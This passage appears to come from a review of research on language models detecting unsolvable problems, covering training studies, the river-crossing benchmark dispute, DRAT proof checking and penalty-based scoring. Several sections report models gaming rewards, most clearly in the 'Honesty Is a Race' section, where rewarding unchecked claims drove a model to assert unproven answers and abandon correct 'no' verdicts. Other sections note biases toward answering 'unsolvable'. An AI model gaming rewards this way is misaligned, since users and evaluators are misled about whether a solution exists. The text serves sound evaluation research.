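| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6% / 84.8% | 21.6% / 85.0% | not reported |
| Both kinds, penalty | 62.6% / 81.5% | 24.2% / 74.2% | 40.1% / 46.3% |

Training on solvable problems alone nearly eliminated UNSAT verdicts in Llama3-8B, as expected from the argument about rewards, but it improved detection of unsolvable problems in both Qwen models. Peng and colleagues conclude that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without unsolvable examples, but this is hard to reconcile with Qwen3-4B's gain of 24 points. The Qwen models may have become better at reasoning or just more likely to answer "unsolvable". Distinguishing these explanations would require false-UNSAT rates.

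The penalty had a clearer effect. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained only on solvable problems, where answering "unsolvable" can only lose points, it almost stopped giving that answer. When the training data included unsolvable problems, the penalty lowered detection of them by 3 to 11 points and raised accuracy on solvable problems by 2 to 3. These figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

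The gains transferred poorly to two puzzles that were not in the training data, the sliding-tile 8-puzzle from the earlier tests and Zebra Logic. In Zebra Logic, a list of clues determines, for example, who lives in which house.

| Puzzle and model | Solvable: solved | Unsolvable: detected |
|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, Qwen3-4B | 21.6% → 26.4% | 0% → 15.8% |
| 8-puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.8% → 1.2% | 0% → 1.0% |
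| Zebra Logic, Qwen3-4B | 2.0% → 8.8% | 69.0% → 87.0% |
| Zebra Logic, Qwen3-1.7B | 9.0% → 5.3% | 36.0% → 47.3% |

The model that scored 87% on Zebra Logic solved fewer than one in ten of the solvable puzzles, so it may have called most of those unsolvable too. After training, Qwen3-1.7B solved fewer Zebra puzzles and flagged more as unsolvable, as would happen if it had become more willing to answer "unsolvable".

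### Learning from certified examples

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples instead of rewarding its own answers. They used about 10,000 instances of each problem, roughly half of them unsolvable, and taught the model to write either a solution or "no", without any reasoning. An exact solver labelled the 3-colouring instances.

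The main problem studied, minor-embedding, comes from quantum computing. The task is to fit a network onto a chip whose qubits each link to only a few others. Each point in the network becomes a connected chain of up to three qubits, and no two chains may share a qubit. If two points are linked in the network, the chip must have a link between their chains.

Counting can show that some networks don't fit. If each qubit has at most six links, a chain of three qubits has at most 18 link ends. Connecting the three takes at least two links, which use four ends, so at most 14 links can leave the chain. A point with 15 neighbours therefore can't fit on it. Similar bounds come from comparing the qubits and links the network needs with the totals on the chip.

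When an instance passed these checks, the researchers ran an exact solver for up to 60 seconds. Of 20,000 instances, the checks and the solver together certified 4,816 as UNSAT and found solutions for 5,281, leaving about half unsettled. The UNSAT labels are therefore reliable, but they cover only instances that counting or a minute of search could prove unsolvable.

For each test instance, the researchers sampled eight answers from the trained model. They accepted any valid solution and otherwise took a majority vote between "yes" and "no".

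| Problem and model | SAT: says "yes" | SAT: valid solution | UNSAT: says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-colouring, trained Llama | 95.8% | 6.8% | 81.9% |
| 3-colouring, GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.3% | 24.3% | 100% |
| Minor-embedding, trained Llama | 100% | 23.4% | 99.8% |
| Minor-embedding, GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 55.0% | 31.2% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 recognised every uncolourable graph but failed to say "yes" to 72% of the colourable ones. With equal numbers of colourable and uncolourable graphs, 95% of the trained model's "no" answers would be right, compared with only 58% of GPT-5.2's if all its failures were "no" answers. But the trained model had become much better at telling whether a graph could be coloured than at colouring it, and found valid colourings for only 6.8% of the colourable graphs.

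The researchers also tested the model on unfamiliar kinds of graph and, for minor-embedding, a different chip layout. Detection of UNSAT minor-embedding instances fell from 99.8% to 75.6%. For 3-colouring it barely changed, from 81.9% to 81.6%, but many of the new UNSAT graphs contained an obvious contradiction. To get enough UNSAT cases, the researchers had planted groups of four points that all link to each other and so need four colours. In one of the two new families, most graphs are built by linking each new point to two earlier ones, which always leaves at least one of the three colours free for the new point. These graphs are therefore UNSAT only if they contain a planted group.

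Wang and colleagues also compared their model with a solver program that ChatGPT had written for minor-embedding. The program proved 17.2% of the UNSAT instances infeasible within a minute, while the trained model output "no" for 99.8%. This comparison is unfair to the program, which returned no verdict when it ran out of time, whereas the model's "no" came without a proof. The researchers had certified the UNSAT labels with their own counting rules and solver under the same time limit, so a user with those tools could get the same verdicts with proofs.

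### Better proofs or familiar patterns?

A model can detect unsolvable instances by finding a contradiction or by recognising patterns left by the method used to make them unsolvable. The trained Llama model more likely relies on these patterns, because it writes "no" without any reasoning, and a few passes through its layers are far too little computation for a complete search on a graph with up to 300 points.

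The evidence on UnsolvableRL is mixed. Some of its unsolvable networks contain dead ends that a model can spot without searching. On the Hamiltonian cycle problems, training raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate from 57% to 94.5%, but the share of solvable networks it solved rose only from 37.5% to 41.1%. On easy mazes, detection rose from 55.6% to 98.9% and the share of solvable mazes solved rose from 32.7% to 96.5%, as one would expect if the model had learned to search better. Peng and colleagues reproduce some good arguments for impossibility, but DeepSeek-V3.2-R wrote them, not the Qwen or Llama models in the training experiments.

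Testing models on unsolvable instances without the familiar flaws could distinguish between the two explanations. The Petersen graph has ten points with three links each and no dead ends or bottlenecks, yet no round trip visits every point once. A ring of ten points, each also linked to the one opposite, has the same number of points and links but does allow such a trip. A model that only looked for such flaws couldn't tell the two graphs apart. Models may have memorised the Petersen graph because it is famous, so the test would need many pairs of less familiar graphs.

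Requiring a certificate is even more demanding. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. Each solvable puzzle has an unsolvable twin that differs by one item in one rule. To justify a "no", the model must give a certificate listing everything that does follow. A program then checks that no rule adds anything to the list and that the goal is not on it.

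When the researchers rewarded only answers with valid certificates, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model continued to answer "no" on 90% to 99.5% of the unsolvable puzzles. The share of its "no" certificates that were valid rose from 77% to 86% on the easier puzzles and from 66% to 77% on the harder ones. A model can recognise an unsolvable puzzle without being able to produce a valid certificate, so the increase is good evidence that training improved the model's reasoning. But the puzzles have only 20 items, so a certificate is always short.

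Rewarding unchecked answers can undo this. If a valid certificate earns *r* and the model produces one with probability *p*, attempting one earns *pr* on average. An unchecked answer that always earns *b* has the higher average reward whenever *b* is larger than *pr*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this by rewarding claims that the goal follows, even without a proof. When *pr* was 92% of *b*, the model's rate of correct "no" answers fell from 94% to between 4% and 15% in three runs, then recovered only to between 20% and 47%.

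UnsolvableRL checks each verdict against the known label, so a false "unsolvable" loses points, but a correct guess earns as much as a proof. *VeriLogic* (2026), a method that rewards models for valid proofs, also scores negative verdicts against the label, and it warns that the lack of an accepted proof does not show that a negative verdict is correct. For small unsatisfiable formulas, a trainer could instead require a resolution proof and check every step. Under that rule, if even the shortest proof were too long to write out, the model could earn a reward only by abstaining.

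## How to score a claim that no solution exists

Scoring UNSAT claims requires knowing whether each instance has a solution. A 2025 dispute over an Apple paper shows what can go wrong without that knowledge.

### The river crossing that nobody could solve

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and increased the size until the models failed. In one, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were up to three pairs, and three people when there were more. The prompt asked how everyone should cross, and a simulator carried out the model's list of moves. A single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. Models did very badly on this puzzle, and the researchers took the results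 on all four as evidence that reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that a boat for three is too small to get six or more pairs across, so models had been marked as failing for not solving unsolvable problems. No reply could have been marked correct, because every list of moves that gets everyone across breaks a rule, and "this is impossible" is not a list of moves. An exhaustive search would have exposed the mistake almost instantly, since 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have at most 8,192 positions.

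In its revised form, Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" tests at most five pairs and replies that accuracy mostly collapses at three pairs anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, failed the three-pair crossing, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen's objection is correct, but it doesn't explain the failures on these smaller puzzles.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable crossings and ten attempts at each. A crossing is solvable if the boat holds at least four people, or if it holds *k* people and there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

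The number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard a crossing is. The 100-pair crossing can be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. This gets everyone over in 197 crossings without ever separating an actor from their agent. The routine doesn't work with a boat for three, which can't carry two pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the original failures occurred because the puzzles were unsolvable. That goes too far, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed a solvable one. Their rerun contained no impossible crossings, so it doesn't show whether Gemini would have recognised one. Impossible crossings would make good test questions if the prompt allowed "impossible" as an answer and the grader accepted it.

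A reference solver can also give a wrong verdict. For some graph problems, Pati and colleagues had to bypass a filter in one of their tools because it rejected valid graphs that were not in its standard form. The filter could have caused some solvable instances to be labeled UNSAT. Evaluators should therefore check a solution for each SAT label and a proof for each UNSAT label.

Dropping the instances that the solver can't settle, as Pati and colleagues did, keeps the labels reliable but removes the ones that are hardest for a solver. An evaluator could instead keep them in a separate set. A model that finds a valid solution to one of them deserves credit, but the evaluator can't score an UNSAT claim made without a proof.

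### A program that always answers UNSAT

The next choice is how many SAT and UNSAT instances to include. *MathConstraint* has 228 SAT and 101 UNSAT instances, so a program that always answered UNSAT would score 30.7% overall and 100% on the UNSAT instances. Two models that could run code are a useful comparison with this program. A SAT answer counted as correct only if it included a valid solution.

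| | All instances | SAT part | UNSAT part | Average of the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always UNSAT | 30.7% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.9% | 4% | 96% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 75% | 95% | 85% |

On the UNSAT part alone, Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, and the program that ignores every question scored higher than both. Llama and that program have the same average score across the two parts.

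If the score counts only the verdict, a model can score well by always claiming that a solution exists. In the test by Pati and colleagues, a program that always answered SAT would get 69.3% of the verdicts right. Eight of the twelve models scored lower than that without tools, partly because a reply without a verdict counted as wrong.

The problem type alone can also predict the verdict. In *MathConstraint*, 31 of the 39 problem types contain only SAT instances or only UNSAT instances. A program that gave each instance the more common verdict for its type, without reading the instance, would get 273 of the 329 verdicts right (83%), more than any model did without tools. It would detect 84% of the UNSAT instances and make false UNSAT claims on 18% of the SAT ones, so averaging its accuracy on the two groups would not reveal that it ignores the instances.

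A model doesn't know these counts, but it could learn from similar problems which types usually have solutions. To guard against this, an evaluator can include both solvable and unsolvable problems of every type and size. It is even better to use pairs of nearly identical problems, one solvable and one not, and score them with the Accurate Differentiation Rate from the formula tests.

### How often an UNSAT claim is right

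A user who reads "no solution exists" wants to know how likely that is to be true. This depends on how common UNSAT instances are, as well as on the detection rate and the false-UNSAT rate. Suppose a model detects 90% of UNSAT instances and wrongly claims UNSAT on 10% of SAT instances. The table shows the results on 1,000 instances for two different mixes of SAT and UNSAT.

| | 30% UNSAT | 5% UNSAT |
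|---|---|---|
| UNSAT instances | 300 | 50 |
| Correct UNSAT claims | 270 | 45 |
| SAT instances | 700 | 950 |
| False UNSAT claims | 70 | 95 |
| Share of UNSAT claims that are right | 79% | 32% |

The model is equally good in both columns. But when nearly every instance has a solution, even a low false-UNSAT rate produces more false claims than there are UNSAT instances to find. In general, if a share *q* of the instances is UNSAT, the detection rate is *d* and the false-UNSAT rate is *f*, the share of UNSAT claims that are right is

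*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

When UNSAT instances are rare, better detection barely increases the share of UNSAT claims that are correct. In the 5% column, raising *d* from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 32% to 34%. Lowering *f* from 10% to 1%, with *d* still at 90%, would increase it to 83%.

With tools, 93% to 98% of GPT-5.5's UNSAT claims on *MathConstraint* were right. By the same calculation, if only 5% of the instances had been UNSAT and the model's error rates had stayed the same, 62% to 85% of its UNSAT claims would have been right.

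A school that found a timetable last year, with much the same teachers and rooms, is probably closer to the 5% case than to the 30% case. For 95% of its UNSAT claims to be right there, a model that detects 90% of UNSAT instances could make false claims on at most about one in 400 SAT instances. A model that made no false claims on 228 SAT instances could still have a true rate as high as 1.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 400 would take about 1,200 SAT instances with no false claims.

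An evaluator should therefore publish the number of SAT and UNSAT instances and the number of each kind of error. Readers can then work out how reliable a claim of no solution is for their own mix of instances.

### Wording the prompt and sorting the replies

"How should they cross the river?" implies that a crossing exists, and the *MathConstraint* prompt leaves no room for abstention. A better prompt offers three answers:

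- a solution
- "no solution exists", with an argument
- "I could not determine whether a solution exists"

The matching tests showed that offering a "no solution" answer can increase both correct and false UNSAT claims, so the evaluator should use the same wording for every model and publish it. The prompt should also state the penalty for each kind of mistake, because the penalties determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

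The evaluator then has to sort the replies. Pati and colleagues separate wrong verdicts from invalid solutions, replies that ran out of tokens, replies their program couldn't read, and runs that used up their rounds of code. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 18 wrong verdicts and 56 unreadable replies. A single failure count would have hidden that formatting was the larger problem.

The rules for sorting responses can change which model ranks first. The *MathConstraint* scores with tools include answers that the evaluator found in a model's last message, and excluding those answers changes the models' ranking.

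| Model, with tools | Including answers found in the last message | Formal submissions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.9% | 66.0% |

GPT-5.5 leads under the lenient rule and comes last of these three under the strict one. The lenient rule is better for judging how well a model solves problems, but it can lead to abstentions being counted as UNSAT claims. For example, a model that ends with "my search found nothing" has abstained, but a program that looks only for the word "nothing" or an empty list would record an UNSAT verdict.

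### Checking a proof line by line

A correct UNSAT verdict is weak evidence of a correct argument, because a random guess between the two verdicts is right half the time. Models in the Prolog tests often gave a bad reason for a correct verdict. If the argument matters, the evaluator has to check it separately.

The strictest option for logical formulas is a certificate in DRAT, a standard format for proofs that a formula is UNSAT. A DRAT file lists, in order, the clauses that a solver adds or deletes. For each added clause, a separate program called a checker does the following:

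1. It assumes that every literal in the new clause is false.
2. It fills in all the values that the formula and the clauses accepted so far then force.
3. If this makes some clause false, the assumption was impossible, so the new clause must hold and the checker accepts it.

The proof is complete when the checker accepts the empty clause. For the four-clause formula from the first section, the proof has two lines, (a) and the empty clause.

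To check (a), the program assumes that *a* is false. Then (a or b) forces *b* to be true, which makes (a or not b) false, so the program accepts (a). The empty clause has no literals, so the program assumes nothing when checking it. The accepted clause (a) forces *a* to be true, (not a or b) then forces *b* to be true, and this makes (not a or not b) false. The program therefore accepts the empty clause, which shows that the formula is UNSAT.

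The same two lines fail if the formula lacks its last clause. The program still accepts (a), but it rejects the empty clause because *a* = *b* = true satisfies every clause. A correct checker never accepts a false UNSAT claim, regardless of the text around it.

DRAT also allows a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, as long as adding it can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. For example, if no clause contains *not a*, a solver may add (a), because setting *a* to true can't make any clause false. The checker uses an additional test for such clauses. These clauses let a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations, which makes short proofs possible for the pigeonhole formulas that need very long proofs in ordinary resolution. Deleting clauses is always safe for an UNSAT proof, since a formula with fewer clauses can't have fewer solutions.

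*Monochromatic 4-AP avoidance in 2-colorings of Z/pZ for primes p ≥ 5* (Maverick, 2025) shows the procedure in use. The problem is to colour the positions around a circle red or blue so that no four evenly spaced positions have the same colour, including sets of four whose steps go around the circle more than once. When the number of positions is a prime of at least 5, such a colouring exists only for 5, 7 and 11.

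Each group of four positions gives two clauses, one requiring a red position and the other a blue one. A circle of 13 positions has 13 variables and 312 clauses, and a circle of 997 has nearly two million. For every prime from 13 to 997, the solver CaDiCaL returned UNSAT and wrote a DRAT proof, which the checker drat-trim confirmed. For the three solvable sizes, another script turned the solver's assignment into a colouring and tested every group of four.

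If drat-trim is not installed when someone reruns Maverick's main script, the script skips the proof check but still adds the prime to a list labelled "DRAT verified or declared". A second script, which covers circles of 13 to 34 positions, bases its final result on the solver's verdicts even if a proof check has failed. Maverick reports that the proofs did pass, so the published result stands. An evaluator should still record unchecked solver verdicts and checked proofs in separate columns.

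An independent checker becomes more useful as language models start to modify solvers. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoModSAT, a system that uses DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite functions inside a solver. On average, the resulting solvers performed over 30% better than two leading ones, Kissat and CaDiCaL. One rewritten function decides when the solver abandons its current choices and starts again, and also clears out learned clauses. A bug in code like this could produce a wrong verdict. A DRAT checker would reject a false UNSAT result because it checks the proof against the formula without relying on the solver's code.

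### Cores and case splits

A long DRAT proof means little to a school administrator, who would learn more from a minimal unsatisfiable core. If a model names a set of constraints that supposedly conflict, the evaluator can run a solver on those constraints alone. If the solver finds a solution, the explanation is wrong, though the verdict may still be right. If it proves that there is none, the verdict is right, and the deletion procedure from the section on encodings shows whether the core is minimal.

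A model can also divide the problem into cases and derive a contradiction in each. An auditor has to check that the cases cover every possibility, that each forced value follows, and that each case ends with a broken constraint. For logical formulas, a DRAT checker can make these checks. If assuming *x* leads to a contradiction, then (not *x*) must hold, so each case that ends in a contradiction can be written as a clause.

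The ten-variable formula in the section on written reasoning had three cases: x9 true, x9 false with x4 true, and both false. In the proof, the first two become the clauses (not x9) and (x9 or not x4), which together force both variables to be false. This is the third case, so the last line of the proof is the empty clause. A model only has to write these three lines, and the checker fills in the forced values. If the model omits a case that contains a solution, the checker rejects the proof.

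### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves only that the problem as encoded has no solution, and in Maverick's problem a small choice in the encoding can change the verdict. When the number of positions isn't prime, some steps can return to the starting position before reaching four different ones. On a circle of 22, for instance, a step of 11 only alternates between two opposite positions. Maverick counts only groups of four different positions, and under that rule the circle of 22 has a valid colouring.

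Suppose a model's encoding included the repeated positions as well. Opposite positions would then need different colours, and the formula would be UNSAT. To see why, take the 11 even-numbered positions, which form a smaller circle of their own. Apart from rotations, reflections and swapping the colours, a circle of 11 has only one valid colouring:

R R B R R R B B B R B

Reading around the end of this row gives B, R, B, R at four evenly spaced positions. Replacing the second and fourth with the positions opposite them on the circle of 22, which have the other colour, gives four blue positions that are still evenly spaced. No colouring can avoid having four evenly spaced positions of the same colour.

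A solver could produce a valid certificate for that formula, and drat-trim would confirm it. But a user who asked Maverick's question would receive a false UNSAT claim.

### Penalties, abstentions and timeouts

Plain accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so abstaining can never raise a model's score. Suppose two models are each given 1,000 instances, 300 of them UNSAT. Model A always gives a verdict, while model B abstains when unsure.

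| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions | 630 | 630 |
| Correct UNSAT claims | 270 | 180 |
| False UNSAT claims | 70 | 7 |
| False SAT claims | 30 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 183 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 81% |
| Share of UNSAT claims that are right | 79% | 96% |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but a user who can't check UNSAT claims would be better off with model B. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each false UNSAT claim loses 9, model A scores 270 and model B scores 747. Model B scores higher with any penalty above about 1.4.

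If a correct UNSAT claim earns 1 point, a false one loses *c* points, and abstaining earns 0, then a claim has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 90% for a penalty of 9 and 95% for a penalty of 19. The right penalty depends on what a false claim would cost the user, such as the salary of a teacher the school didn't need.

Giving credit for abstention can create the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.9 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.9 from each score and multiplying by ten gives 1, 0 and −9, which are the scores under the penalty scheme. On a fixed set of instances, the two schemes rank models identically if each gives all wrong answers the same score.

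Penalties still have two advantages. Under the credit scheme, a program that abstained every time would score 90%, the same as model A, and a reader might mistake that score for competence. Under the penalty scheme, it would score zero. A separate penalty also lets the evaluator penalize false UNSAT claims more than false SAT claims, since a user can catch a false SAT claim by checking the solution.

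"I found none" should count as an abstention on both SAT and UNSAT instances. If the wording is ambiguous, as in "there seems to be no solution", the evaluator can ask the model to choose one of the three permitted answers.

A timeout should get the same score as an abstention, but the evaluator should count timeouts separately, because the model may never have recognised that it was stuck and might have reached a verdict with a larger budget. The evaluator should report the time limit alongside the number of timeouts.

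People who compare exact solvers often use a score called PAR-2, which Sun and colleagues also use. It averages the running times, counting each unsolved instance as twice the time limit, so with a limit of 5,000 seconds a timeout counts as 10,000. This works for solvers because their verdicts are rarely wrong. A language model that wrote "UNSAT" after one second would get an excellent PAR-2 score on every instance unless the evaluator also penalised false claims.

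### Six replies scored

The scoring sheet below uses the four-clause formula, which is UNSAT, and the same formula without its last clause, which has the single solution *a* = *b* = true. A correct answer earns 1 point, a false UNSAT claim loses 9 points, and any other response earns 0. The last column applies if an UNSAT claim needs a valid proof to earn its point.

| Formula | Reply | Classification | Verdict only | Proof required |
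|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clauses | "SAT: *a* is true and *b* is false" | invalid witness | 0 | 0 |
| Three clauses | "UNSAT: if *a* is false, two clauses conflict" | false UNSAT claim | −9 | −9 |
| Three clauses | "I found no solution but didn't try every assignment" | abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Four clauses | "UNSAT: if *a* is false, two clauses conflict" | correct UNSAT verdict, incomplete argument | 1 | 0 |
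| Four clauses | "UNSAT", with the two-line DRAT proof | correct UNSAT verdict, valid certificate | 1 | 1 |
| Four clauses | none before the time limit | timeout | 0 | 0 |
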